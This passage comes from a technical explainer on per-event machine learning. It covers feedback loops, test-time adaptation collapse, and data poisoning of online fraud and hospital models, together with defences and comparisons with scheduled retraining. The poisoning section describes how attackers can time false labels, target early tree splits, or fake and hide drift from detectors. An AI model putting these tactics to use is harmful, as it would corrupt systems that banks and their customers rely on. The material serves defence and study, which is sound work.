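| One gradient step on the newest batch | Largest |
| Full refit on the past year only | Among the largest |
| One step on all new data, without the original training data | Sharp at first, then close to a full refit on all data |
| One step on all data, including the original training data | Among the smallest |
| Full refit on all data | Among the smallest |

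Refitting on the past year, the scheme closest to per-event learning, did worst. It had done best in an earlier study of the same hospital's data, which did not simulate the feedback loop, because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. With clean labels, a random forest updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997, but it did worse when the loop was running.

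AUC, the most common summary score, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. In one experiment with logistic regression, AUC stayed stable while false alarms multiplied, because the feedback loop raised survivors' scores without much changing the order of patients.

Adam and colleagues simulated trust in two ways. With constant trust, clinicians accepted a fixed share of the model's false alarms, between 50% and 90%, and its false positive rate rose more slowly than with blind trust. With conditional trust, the share they accepted was 1 minus the model's latest false positive rate on clean training data, so they trusted the model less as that rate rose. This helped XGBoost, a type of tree ensemble, but not a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose quickly, which reduced its false alarms on the clean training data, so the simulated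 clinicians trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients.

The crude remedy of discarding every new patient whom the model had predicted would die worked best, coming closest to an ideal remedy that removes exactly the false labels. Randomly discarding deaths until the death rate matched that of the original data worked nearly as well. Discarding the deaths the model was least confident about worked worse than discarding at random.

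Adam and colleagues acknowledge that these results are a worst case by design. The results come from altered records, not from patients harmed by a model. On a simple synthetic dataset, the models recovered once enough clean labels had accumulated.

### Thresholds, model size and update frequency

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) then examined what strengthens the loop. They added datasets on income and credit risk, and compared logistic regression with neural networks of one to four hidden layers. For the hospital data, they trained the models on patients from 1996 to 1998, then updated them on each year's patients and tested them on the next year's.

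The decision threshold matters most when one class is rare. In the earlier bank example, the model flagged 1,200 genuine payments out of a million, a false positive rate of only 0.12%. If each false alarm became a fraud label, the day's data would hold 2,200 fraud labels, 1,200 of them false. Adam and colleagues found that choosing the threshold in the usual way, by maximising F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), led to a false positive rate of 19% on the hospital data. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 and a false positive rate of 9% gave better performance on average after 2002.

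Correcting labels worked better than raising the threshold. A model with a 20% false positive rate and half of its errors used as labels deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate and all of its errors used as labels, even though both produced about the same number of false labels at first. A higher threshold removes only the errors near the boundary, while random corrections also remove some confident errors.

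Larger models amplified their errors faster because they had more capacity to fit false labels. At a 20% false positive rate, logistic regression deteriorated far less than the four-layer network, which is a point in favour of simple partial-fit models. However, the network was better once it had enough clean data. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting a network's flexibility, substantially reduced the damage.

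The effect of frequent updating depended on which data each update used. When each update used all the data so far, including the original training set, update frequency made no significant difference. With a sliding window of 5,000 examples, updating every 500 examples was markedly worse than updating every 2,500. A partial-fit model with a constant learning rate resembles the sliding window, because the influence of clean data fades. A Hoeffding tree leaf that has not split is closer to a model updated on all the data so far. Neither study updated a model after every event, so the comparisons with partial-fit models and Hoeffding trees are inferences.

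Methods for finding mislabelled examples did poorly. On the credit data, none of the three that Adam and colleagues tested identified the loop's false labels better than chance. The errors are systematic, so they agree with the predictions of a model that has learned them. Discarding all predicted positives again worked best on the hospital data. Hausman rescaling, a less demanding method, also helped. It raises the model's predicted probability to allow for the known false positive rate before computing the loss. With a rate of 20%, a prediction of 0.51 becomes 0.61, so a doubtful "died" label pushes the model's predictions up less.

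Hospitals often evaluate a model in a silent trial, where clinicians do not see its predictions. A silent trial cannot reveal this kind of loop, because the predictions cannot affect the labels. Adam and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of patients and asking clinicians for their own judgement immediately before and after they see the prediction. They also suggest excluding unreliable cases from updates.

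### When a warning works

A correct prediction can also corrupt the training data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure does not fall, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining on these outcomes leads the model to classify similar patients as safe.

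Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when a team repeatedly replaces a risk score with one fitted to the latest outcomes. Suppose 60% of a group of patients would need emergency admission if nobody acted, and doctors reduce that risk by half the score they see. The first score is 60%, so doctors cut the risk by 30 percentage points, and the next score is 30%. Doctors then cut the original 60% risk by only 15 points, and the following score is 45%. The swings shrink with each update, and the score settles at 40%.

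If doctors instead reduce the risk by the full score, the scores alternate between 60% and 0% forever. Every other version scores the patients at 0%, so doctors do nothing to lower their risk, and 60% of them are admitted. Liley and colleagues prove that, in general, the score ends up alternating between two values if, near the balance point, a small rise in one version's score lowers the next version's by at least as much.

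Small, frequent updates can help here. A learner that moves a thousandth of the way towards each new outcome would gradually approach the balance point instead of jumping between extremes. That point is 40% if doctors reduce the risk by half the score and 30% if they reduce it by the full score. But the swings can return if doctors react even more strongly and the labels arrive late.

Even a score that settles may be undesirable. A settled score of 40% is accurate only while doctors keep acting on it, and it doesn't show that untreated patients face a 60% risk. Liley and colleagues also prove that the settled score does not generally minimise the number of bad outcomes, and that a better-fitting method can worsen measured performance.

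They suggest three ways out:

- **Modelling the interventions.** The team records what doctors did and estimates the untreated risk. This usually requires observing each patient several times.
- **A hold-out group.** For some randomly chosen people, nobody computes a score, so their outcomes are unaffected by it. They also lose any benefit of the score.
- **Controlling the interventions.** The team fixes the score and adjusts what doctors do in response to it.

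None of this is necessary if nobody acts on the score, but many scores exist to prompt action. One is Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the difficulty of developing the score's fourth version when general practitioners could already see the third and act on it.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues in Toronto, provides the best evidence from a live system. St. Michael's Hospital has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patient records. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and whether they agreed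 was associated with what they did next. The researchers then retrained models under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. A rate of 10% best matched the hospital's experience.

AUC fell by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up over time. The effect was much smaller than in the intensive-care simulations, partly because few alerts changed the outcome. The study covered one hospital and 100 alerts, and the researchers had to assume which patients an alert had saved.

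Removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may reduce the bias, according to Colacci and colleagues. However, this group also includes patients whose alerts were false alarms, and without them in the retraining data, the model cannot learn which of its alerts were unnecessary.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while its measured performance holds up after deployment, and that a decline in its ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that the model is helping patients.

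### Cases that never get a label

Suppose the model wrongly treats all payments from one small country as fraud. The bank declines them, so no "genuine" labels arrive from that country and the error persists. The accuracy score doesn't fall either, because nobody can score a prediction without a label. A fraud that the bank approves does eventually produce a label, so the data can correct the model where it is too lenient but not where it is too strict.

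In predictive policing, missing labels can also amplify a small difference between areas. Adam and colleagues report that Ensign and colleagues analysed a system that sends patrols to areas in proportion to the crimes police discover there. Patrols find crime where they go, and each discovery sends more patrols to the same area. If one area starts with a slightly higher crime rate, it eventually receives all the patrols.

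The usual remedy is to accept some cases at random. The bank's model flags 2,000 payments a day, 800 of them fraudulent. If the bank approved a random 1% of the flagged payments, it would get 20 true labels a day and let through about eight frauds. To represent all the flagged payments, each of the 20 would need a weight of 100 in training. In a partial-fit model, that weight makes the update step 100 times as long, so the remedy can cause the same kind of instability as an unscaled input.

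Randomness is harder to defend in medicine. Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept it, because two similar patients could receive inconsistent predictions.

### When a loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked when a loop stops growing by itself. In their setting, a dataset grows each round by some examples that people labelled and some that the current model labelled, and the next model trains on everything. Let s be the model's share of the new labels. Let δ be the most bias that one round of training adds, where bias means a distorted proportion of some kind of answer. They proved that

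total bias ≤ δ / (1 − s)

This has the same form as the illustration above, with s in place of k. If the model labels half of the new examples, the bias can at most double, and if it labels 80%, the bias can grow up to fivefold. A steady supply of independent labels therefore limits how much the bias can grow, however long the loop runs, provided that δ is small and does not grow with the size of the dataset.

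δ stays small when the model gives answers in the same proportions as its training data. Suppose a leaf in the bank's tree has counted 60 genuine and 40 fraudulent payments. It answers "genuine" every time. If it trained on its own answers for 1,000 payments, it would count 1,060 genuine and 40 fraudulent, and the fraud share would fall from 40% to 3.6%. If it instead labelled each payment at random, with a 40% chance of "fraud", the share would stay near 40%.

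Taori and Hashimoto found both behaviours in experiments. They trained image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, the share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and overall accuracy had improved because there was more data. In photographs of activities that the dataset associated with women, the first model labelled 90% of the people female, compared with 70% in the data. After 16 rounds, the share had risen to 97%.

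For text, the outcome depended on how the model generated it. When a small language model drew its words at random from the likely candidates, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theoretical bound. The model's initial error was a poor estimate of δ.

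These models kept all their data, and the bias grew more when Taori and Hashimoto held the training set at its original size. A partial-fit model whose memory fades resembles the fixed-size case, so the reassuring image result may not apply to it.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treated the loop as a dynamical system, a rule that turns each round's data into the next round's. They tracked the gap between the model's predictions and the labels in its data. In experiments with linear models on synthetic data, this gap changed according to how often users' outcomes depended on a prediction and how closely those outcomes followed it.

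| Share of outcomes that depend on a prediction | How closely they follow it | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Exactly | Shrinks towards zero |
| 100% | Loosely, with added noise | Grows without limit |
| 10% | Fairly closely | Stays about the same |

Most combinations led to one of the two extremes. The gap shrinks because the labels have become copies of the predictions, so it no longer measures whether the model is right. A test-then-train score would approach 100% in such a loop.

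### Adapting without labels

A model's errors return most directly when it learns from its own predictions. Researchers study this mainly in image recognition, where it is called test-time adaptation. A trained network receives images from unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, and adjusts itself using only those images. Tent, a basic method, changes the network to make its predictions more confident, whether or not they are right.

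Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, showed that earlier tests had been too short. They built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times the previous length, in which one kind of distortion gradually gave way to another. They said that a method had collapsed if it became less accurate than the same network without adaptation. All but one of the leading methods collapsed. Their own baseline, RDumb, adapted the network but restored its original weights every 1,000 steps:

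| Method | Easy streams | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which also pulls weights towards their original values | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Resetting the model every 1,000 steps limits how long errors can build up. Even EATA, the method that did not collapse in this table, fell below the unadapted model on medium streams when the researchers switched to a different type of network.

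Newer methods have not removed the problem. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested several from 2025 in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. REM reached 66% accuracy on easy streams, compared with 55% for the unadapted network, but 11% on hard streams, compared with 15%. Combining another method, COME, with a previously stable one reduced the stable method's accuracy on hard streams to 0.12%.

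Lim and colleagues also improved on fixed resets, which can come too early or too late and erase everything the model has learned. Their method works in three steps:

1. It measures how far the model's answers are concentrated on a few classes.
2. It compares this with a running average of past concentration.
3. If the concentration is higher than usual, it resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the excess is larger.

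On hard streams, ETA scored 0.3% alone, 9.8% with fixed resets and 17.1% with these adaptive, partial resets. In a further test, lowering the threshold made unnecessary resets more common and improved accuracy.

Another common protection is to have the live model learn from the answers of a teacher, which is a slowly changing average of the model's past weights. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that the averaging only delays the collapse. With the usual setting, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of the model's later weights, including their errors.

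On a standard image stream, one such method reached 27.3% accuracy, well above the unadapted network's 18.0%. When the researchers repeated the stream 20 times, its average fell to 7.9%. With a frozen teacher, it scored 28.8% on the short stream and 31.3% on the long one. A teacher that updated more slowly than the original beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell far behind it over 100, so a method can pass a test and fail later.

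Test length probably also explains some of the reassuring results. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods, including Tent, whose accuracy on one recurring distortion rose from 74.4% to 76.4%. But the stream had 256 batches, about a quarter of the interval between resets in RDumb. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes gradual accumulation of errors (drift) from fast accumulation (collapse), and proposes keeping the mix of labels a model generates from narrowing over time.

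These experiments used neural networks on images, so the figures do not transfer to a fraud model, and the warning signs may not either. When a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes starts predicting only a few of them, the change is obvious. The bank's model already labels 99.8% of payments "genuine", and a complete collapse would raise that only to 100%.

Resets would transfer more easily, since any learner can return to a stored snapshot, but they must happen often enough to keep up with the feedback loop. In the earlier example with immediate labels and k = 0.9, the error passes 49% within an hour, so a nightly reset would leave the bank with a failing model for most of the day.

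## How false and hostile events move a per-event learner

Someone who wants the model to fail can also deliberately feed it false or misleading events, which is called poisoning. The bank is vulnerable to this because many of its labels come from cardholders. A gang that controls some accounts can report genuine payments as fraud.

With scheduled retraining, false reports sit in storage overnight, and staff can look for suspicious clusters and delete them before training. A per-event learner updates on each report immediately and usually discards it. If staff discover the attack a week later, they can't subtract its effect from the weights or counts, and have to restore a copy of the model saved before the attack began.

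An attacker can also exploit the order of events, because the same labels in a different order can leave a partial-fit model with a very different estimate. Timing matters even more when a class is rare. At a learning rate of 0.001, only about one real fraud influences the bank's model at a time, so ten false fraud reports within a minute and a half would outnumber the real ones still affecting it ten to one, although they would make up only 0.001% of the day's events.

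### What the attacker knows and when the damage counts

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, its defences and every event in advance. In its "semi-online" setting, only the final model matters to the attacker, as when a team trains on a stream and then freezes the result. In its "fully-online" setting, the damage adds up over the whole stream, which fits the bank better because its model is always making decisions.

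*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) assumes an attacker who knows only the past events, the current model and its update rule, because no one can know future events such as tomorrow's payments. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also distinguishes attackers who attack a fixed number of times from those whose number of attacks grows with the stream.

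### Attacks on partial-fit models

Wang and Chaudhuri attacked logistic regression, updated one event at a time, on streams of 400 events. The data were spam emails, a synthetic set, and images of digits and clothing. Each model had already learned from clean data and scored above 90% without an attack. The attacker could alter a limited number of events and had to keep every input within a fixed range, so no attack relied on extreme values.

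Attacks that took the order of events into account did more damage than simple label flipping or a method designed for batch training. The most vulnerable models had a learning rate that fell in proportion to 1/t. On that schedule the first step is 400 times as long as the last, and the attacks concentrated on the start of the stream. With a constant rate, they concentrated on the end when only the final model counted. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a model is easy to move when it depends heavily on a few events. They suggest averaging the weights over many updates but did not test this.

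A bank can get the model past its vulnerable early stage by training it on trusted data first. After that, a falling learning rate protects the model but also makes it slower to learn from genuine new fraud.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much worse an attacker does without knowing future events. In their simplest test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters, and the attacker tried to drag them away from their true positions over 500 events. The score added up the distance from the attacker's target and the size of the alterations, so a lower score meant a better attack.

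| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Considers only the current event | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead from past data | 1,265 |
| Knows the whole future | 1,256 |

The planning attacker came within 1% of the fully informed one. It made large alterations early and small ones afterwards to hold the model in place. On ten real datasets, half of them with logistic regression, it matched the informed attacker on the seven where it could plan 80 events ahead and did worse on the three where it could plan only 20. Zhang and colleagues measured the attacker's cost, not the victim's accuracy, and their attacker could alter every event, which few real attackers can do.

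Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied altered labels and derived the effect on accuracy. Let C be the cost of altering labels, so that a low C means a strong attack. For a linear model trained on very large batches, they proved that the weights settle a fraction

d = 1 / (1 + C)

of the way from the correct weights to the attacker's target. If the target is the exact opposite of the correct model, the weights shrink towards zero as d rises and change sign at d = 0.5. At d = 0.49 they have only 2% of their proper length, but every yes/no answer is still right. At d = 0.51 every answer is wrong. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would give no warning before the collapse, whereas the shrinking weights would be visible long before it.

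Smaller batches gave the attacker more influence. At C = 1, an attacker who looks only one step ahead and applies the same alteration to a whole batch moves the average weights this far:

| Events per update | Distance moved towards the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 55% |
| Very many | 50% |

This is a disadvantage of per-event learning, but batching does little to fix it. If the attacker tailors the alteration to each event, the distance is 75% at any batch size. Clean labels help much more. When the attacker can alter only a tenth of the labels in a large batch, the distance at C = 1 falls to about 9%.

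In simulations, the one-step-ahead attack did almost as well as a fully informed one. The similar attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiments failed because it ignored its effect on later models. Margiotta and colleagues included that effect, with a weight calibrated on past data. They also found the collapse in accuracy in logistic regression and in three neural networks trained on real images. But their learners had no defences, and their attacker could see the model's parameters and assign fractional labels, whereas a bank's labels are yes or no.

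### Attacks on trees and forests

The evidence on Hoeffding trees is much thinner. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained five stream learners on network traffic from connected devices and flipped a share of the training labels at random. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Learner | Clean labels | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
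| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |

The two single trees probably look robust at 40% because they had learned nothing that an attack could destroy. Their precision and recall exactly match those of a model that always gives the more common answer, which would score 94.2% on these data. None of the five learners beat that model on clean labels.

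The same study's results for its defence are equally hard to believe. The defence added to each batch a copy that had been put through the same kind of attack. With it, Streaming Random Patches scored 11.2% on clean labels and 90.6% when every label was false. The likely reason is that the data have two classes, so flipping a false label again restores the true one. Nwokoye and colleagues plan repeated runs and significance tests.

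Results for forests trained in batches conflict. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), random forests lost at most 0.75 percentage points on two image datasets with up to 20% of labels flipped, and linear models lost clearly more. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly up to about 60% flipped labels, and a support vector machine was more robust. Tests with random flips may also underestimate the danger. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) describes an attack that estimates how much each flip would reduce accuracy and extends to random forests.

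The way a Hoeffding tree grows suggests that it is vulnerable before it chooses its first test, though none of these experiments isolates this weakness. The tie rule makes the bank's tree choose that test based on only three or four frauds. Ten false fraud reports before that point could determine the test, and in the basic algorithm the choice is permanent. After that, an attacker has to outvote the true labels one leaf at a time, which is hard in a leaf with 10,000 genuine payments but not in a new leaf with ten.

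### False drift and hidden drift

A change detector gives an attacker another target. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two kinds of harm. During a stable period, hostile events can imitate a change, so the learner replaces a good model. With a detector such as DDM, the replacement learns from the attacker's events. During a real change, hostile events that contradict it can slow the learner's adaptation or cancel it.

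One study tested five standard detectors, each with an adaptive Hoeffding tree, on 12 streams of one to ten million events. One set of runs flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random. The other inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial events, each block forming a consistent false pattern. Flipping up to 10% of labels caused tolerable losses, but at higher rates accuracy on many streams approached that of random guessing. With enough false blocks, the trees did worse than random guessing.

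The false blocks did this with far fewer events. A hundred blocks contain 25,000 events, at most 2.5% of any stream. If the blocks were spread evenly over a million events, they were about 10,000 events apart, and an adaptive tree should recover in that time. The size of the effect therefore needs replication.

Korycki and Krawczyk also built a detector of their own, a small neural network that learns what recent events look like and signals drift when it can no longer reconstruct new ones consistently. It reduces the influence of events that look corrupted. Their score compares accuracy on the poisoned stream with accuracy on the clean one. The published formula measures the loss, yet the tables rank higher scores as better, so the figures probably show the share of accuracy retained:

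| Attack | Best-ranked standard detector | Their detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.49–0.87 | 0.69–0.95 |
| False blocks | 0.26–0.74 | 0.60–0.90 |

The new detector ranked first on every stream and stayed first when only 5% to 30% of events had labels. But Korycki and Krawczyk did not design any attack against it. The detector also learns from the stream, so an attacker might gradually teach it to accept hostile events as normal.

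Attackers can also try to avoid detection. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), most detectors assume that changes in the data are unrelated to the deployed model, but an attacker studies the model and adapts to it. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common detection schemes miss real drift when it follows certain patterns. Alarms are not proof of an attack either. In Nwokoye and colleagues' tests, one detector raised 13 alarms for the Hoeffding tree with clean labels and 13 with 40% of the labels flipped.

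### Tay and Gmail

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day of its release, after it posted offensive messages. In its apology, the company blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. It did not say what the vulnerability was, or whether Tay's parameters changed after each message. Microsoft's account therefore does not establish that Tay was a poisoned online learner, though it is often cited as one.

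Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large-scale poisoning attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google did not disclose whether the filter learned from each report, but Bursztein's advice to compare a newly trained classifier with the previous one suggests that it was retrained in separate versions.

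### Filters, bounds and limits on one source

A per-event learner has to reject a hostile event before the update, because it gets no second chance. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, tested three filters on logistic regression, with attackers supplying 10% of the events:

- **Size limit.** The learner ignores any input longer than a set length.
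- **Distance limit.** It ignores an event too far from the centre of its labelled class.
- **Slab filter.** It also measures distance from the class centre, but only along the line that joins the centres of the two classes.

The size limit was the weakest defense. For logistic regression it also caps the length of each step, much as gradient clipping does, but an attacker can send many events that each push the model a short step in the same direction. Wang and colleagues proved that, when an attack is judged only by the final model, the number of hostile events needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. The slab filter was the strongest overall, and in some tests it resisted every attack while keeping 70% to 80% of clean events.

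The damage depended as much on the difficulty of the task as on the filter. In a constructed example with one informative feature, an attacker who supplies one hostile event for every ten clean ones cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean events. In another, with 10,000 features that each appear rarely, the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million. Later clean events repair the damage only if the model learns from them faster than the attacker can poison it, which qualifies the claim in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) that models updated over time are more resistant to traditional poisoning.

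Both distance-based filters need clean data to locate the class centres, and the centres go out of date under concept drift. Filters also discard genuine events, and the best settings mostly kept 70% or 90% of them. The discarded payments would be the unusual ones, such as new kinds of fraud.

A different approach is to calculate the most damage an attacker could do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, assume that each event is hostile with a fixed probability and that the attacker watches the model and adapts. They derive an upper limit on the long-run damage, which engineers can use to choose the strength of regularisation or added noise. The limit has been derived for estimating averages and for linear yes/no classifiers.

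Suppose a model tracks the average payment, which is 60 euros for genuine events, and one event in a hundred is hostile. If the system accepts values up to 10,000 euros, the attacker can push the average to about 159 euros. A lower learning rate only delays this. Capping values at 1,000 euros limits the average to about 69 euros. Regularisation strong enough to halve the estimate would bring 159 euros down to 80, but it would also lower the estimate to 30 euros when there is no attack.

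The assumption of a fixed hostile share fails if a gang saves its false reports for one busy minute. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) similarly objects that most standard defences suit continual learning badly because they assume a small poisoned share. An attacker needs a large share only of the events that still affect the model, not of the whole year's events.

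Bursztein also advised preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. The bank could train the model on at most one fraud report per card per day. A gang with 1,000 cards could still file as many false reports as the day's 1,000 genuine frauds, so the bank would have to apply the limit to groups of linked cards and find the links before the model learned from the reports.

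## Per-event updating measured against scheduled retraining

A bank might accept the extra exposure to false labels if per-event updating made its model much more accurate. Published comparisons give conflicting results on whether it does. In one large experiment, a linear model that learned from every event gained nothing from retraining. On real bank transfers, a model retrained once a month clearly beat every per-event learner. Both results are credible because the experiments differed in how soon labels arrived, how rare the important class was and which models they compared.

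### A linear model that gained nothing from retraining

Dasari ran 3,933 simulations with the linear classifier from scikit-learn. In each one, the relation between inputs and labels changed partway through the stream, abruptly, gradually or back and forth. One dataset was synthetic. The others held records of network traffic, some of it malicious, and loans, some of which defaulted.

The runs compared four policies for fitting a new model: on a fixed schedule, when the recent error rate passed a threshold, when ADWIN detected a change, or never. A run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains, and each new model went into use only after a delay. In one set of runs the model also updated after every event, while in the other it stayed unchanged between retrains.

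Comparing every pair of policies on each dataset and type of change gives 54 comparisons. Dasari called a difference practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points and was large relative to the variation between runs. None of the 54 differences met this standard with per-event updates, while 44 did with a frozen model. The table gives the average accuracy after the change.

| Dataset | Per-event updates, never retrained | Frozen between scheduled retrains | Frozen, never retrained |
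|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 77.4% | 65.8% | 50.5% |
| Network traffic | 96.0% | 84.4% | 28.7% |
| Loans | 71.5% | 70.4% | 48.9% |

Adding scheduled retrains to the per-event learner did not help. On the loan data it slightly lowered accuracy, to 70.2%, because each new model started from a small buffer of recent events and lost what the old one had learned.

The experiment favoured per-event updating in several ways. Labels arrived immediately after each prediction. The retrained model was the same kind of linear model as the per-event learner, so retraining could not introduce a stronger one. The changes were also so severe that, on the network data, a model that reversed every answer of the frozen one would have scored 71%.

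Dasari screened five real datasets and kept only the two in which a frozen model clearly got worse. The results therefore show what per-event updating can do once a model is known to go stale. Fraud models may not always go stale that quickly. One rejected dataset held 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and although 190 of its 428 features had shifted over time, the frozen model did not consistently lose accuracy.

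### Error thresholds and ADWIN as retraining triggers

A bank that freezes its model between retrains has to decide when to fit a new one. Waiting for errors to rise sounds more sensible than following a calendar, but in Dasari's runs it usually did worse. These are the accuracies after the change on synthetic data with a frozen model:

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
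|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The advantage of the error threshold under recurring change did not survive correction for multiple comparisons.

The error-threshold policy retrained when more than 27% of the last 200 answers were wrong. The normal error rate was about 24%, and over 200 answers chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about three points, so the policy kept reacting to noise. When retraining was fast, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the change and not at all afterwards.

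Slower retraining raised this policy's accuracy after an abrupt change from 49.3% to 71.7%. No retrain could start while another was running, so a slow pipeline left some of the allowance for later. The same restriction hurts a fixed schedule. If a retrain takes 520 events and one is scheduled every 500, the system skips every second one. A bank with a nightly schedule and a 25-hour pipeline would get a new model only every other night.

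Under gradual change, ADWIN used only 30% of the allowed retrains, because errors rose too slowly for older and newer results to differ clearly. On the rejected fraud data, it used up its retrains on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. When the model also learned from every event, ADWIN triggered only about one retrain per run even after an abrupt change, because the learner adapted fast enough to keep its error rate steady. This is a drawback for anyone supervising such a model, because its behaviour may change a great deal without ever setting off an alarm based on errors.

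Triggers worked better in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which tested models that predict failures of computing jobs at Google and Alibaba and of hard disks at the storage company Backblaze. On the disk data, a neural network retrained when DDM signalled drift reached an AUC of 0.90 with four retrains, while the same network needed 17 on a fixed schedule. Fewer retrains also mean fewer models to test. The study's detectors compared results for whole days, weeks or months, which smooths out noise, and the number of triggered retrains was not capped.

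Even a useful retraining trigger may not be detecting drift. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that what a detector finds depends on where it divides the data. Suppose the average payment rises steadily from 50 to 60 euros over a month. A detector that compares the first half of the month with the second finds averages of 52.5 and 57.5, a difference of five euros, although the average payment rose by ten. They also observe that models tend to be better when detectors fire more often, up to a point, probably because each alarm triggers retraining on newer data. Higher accuracy after an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the alarm was correct.

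### Eight months of bank transfers

The best evidence on fraud comes from Amekoe and colleagues. Their models estimated the chance that someone would use a newly added bank account number for a fraudulent transfer within 30 days. Most fraudulent accounts came to light within a few days. The bank labelled an account genuine if no fraud had come to light after 30 days.

The researchers tuned and trained the first models on data from September to November 2021, then tested them from January to August 2022. Per-event learners updated as soon as each label arrived. For comparison, the researchers retrained XGBoost, the tree ensemble also used in the hospital simulations, on a schedule. They added a month's data only once its labels were complete, so September's data could enter the model only in early November.

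The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model catches many frauds with few false alarms. A random ranking would score below 0.1% here, so all of these models found useful signals:

| Model | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, retrained monthly on three months | 15.7 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 18.2 | 22.9 | 23.8 | 18.1 | 28.9 | 23.4 |
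| XGBoost, never retrained | 15.7 | 23.1 | 33.8 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12.8 | 22.6 | 19.9 |
| XGBoost, retrained on the latest month only | 15.7 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 14.7 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 9.4 | 14.1 | 22.7 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| Logistic regression, per event | 6.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.8 | 8.9 |
| Hoeffding tree | 4.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
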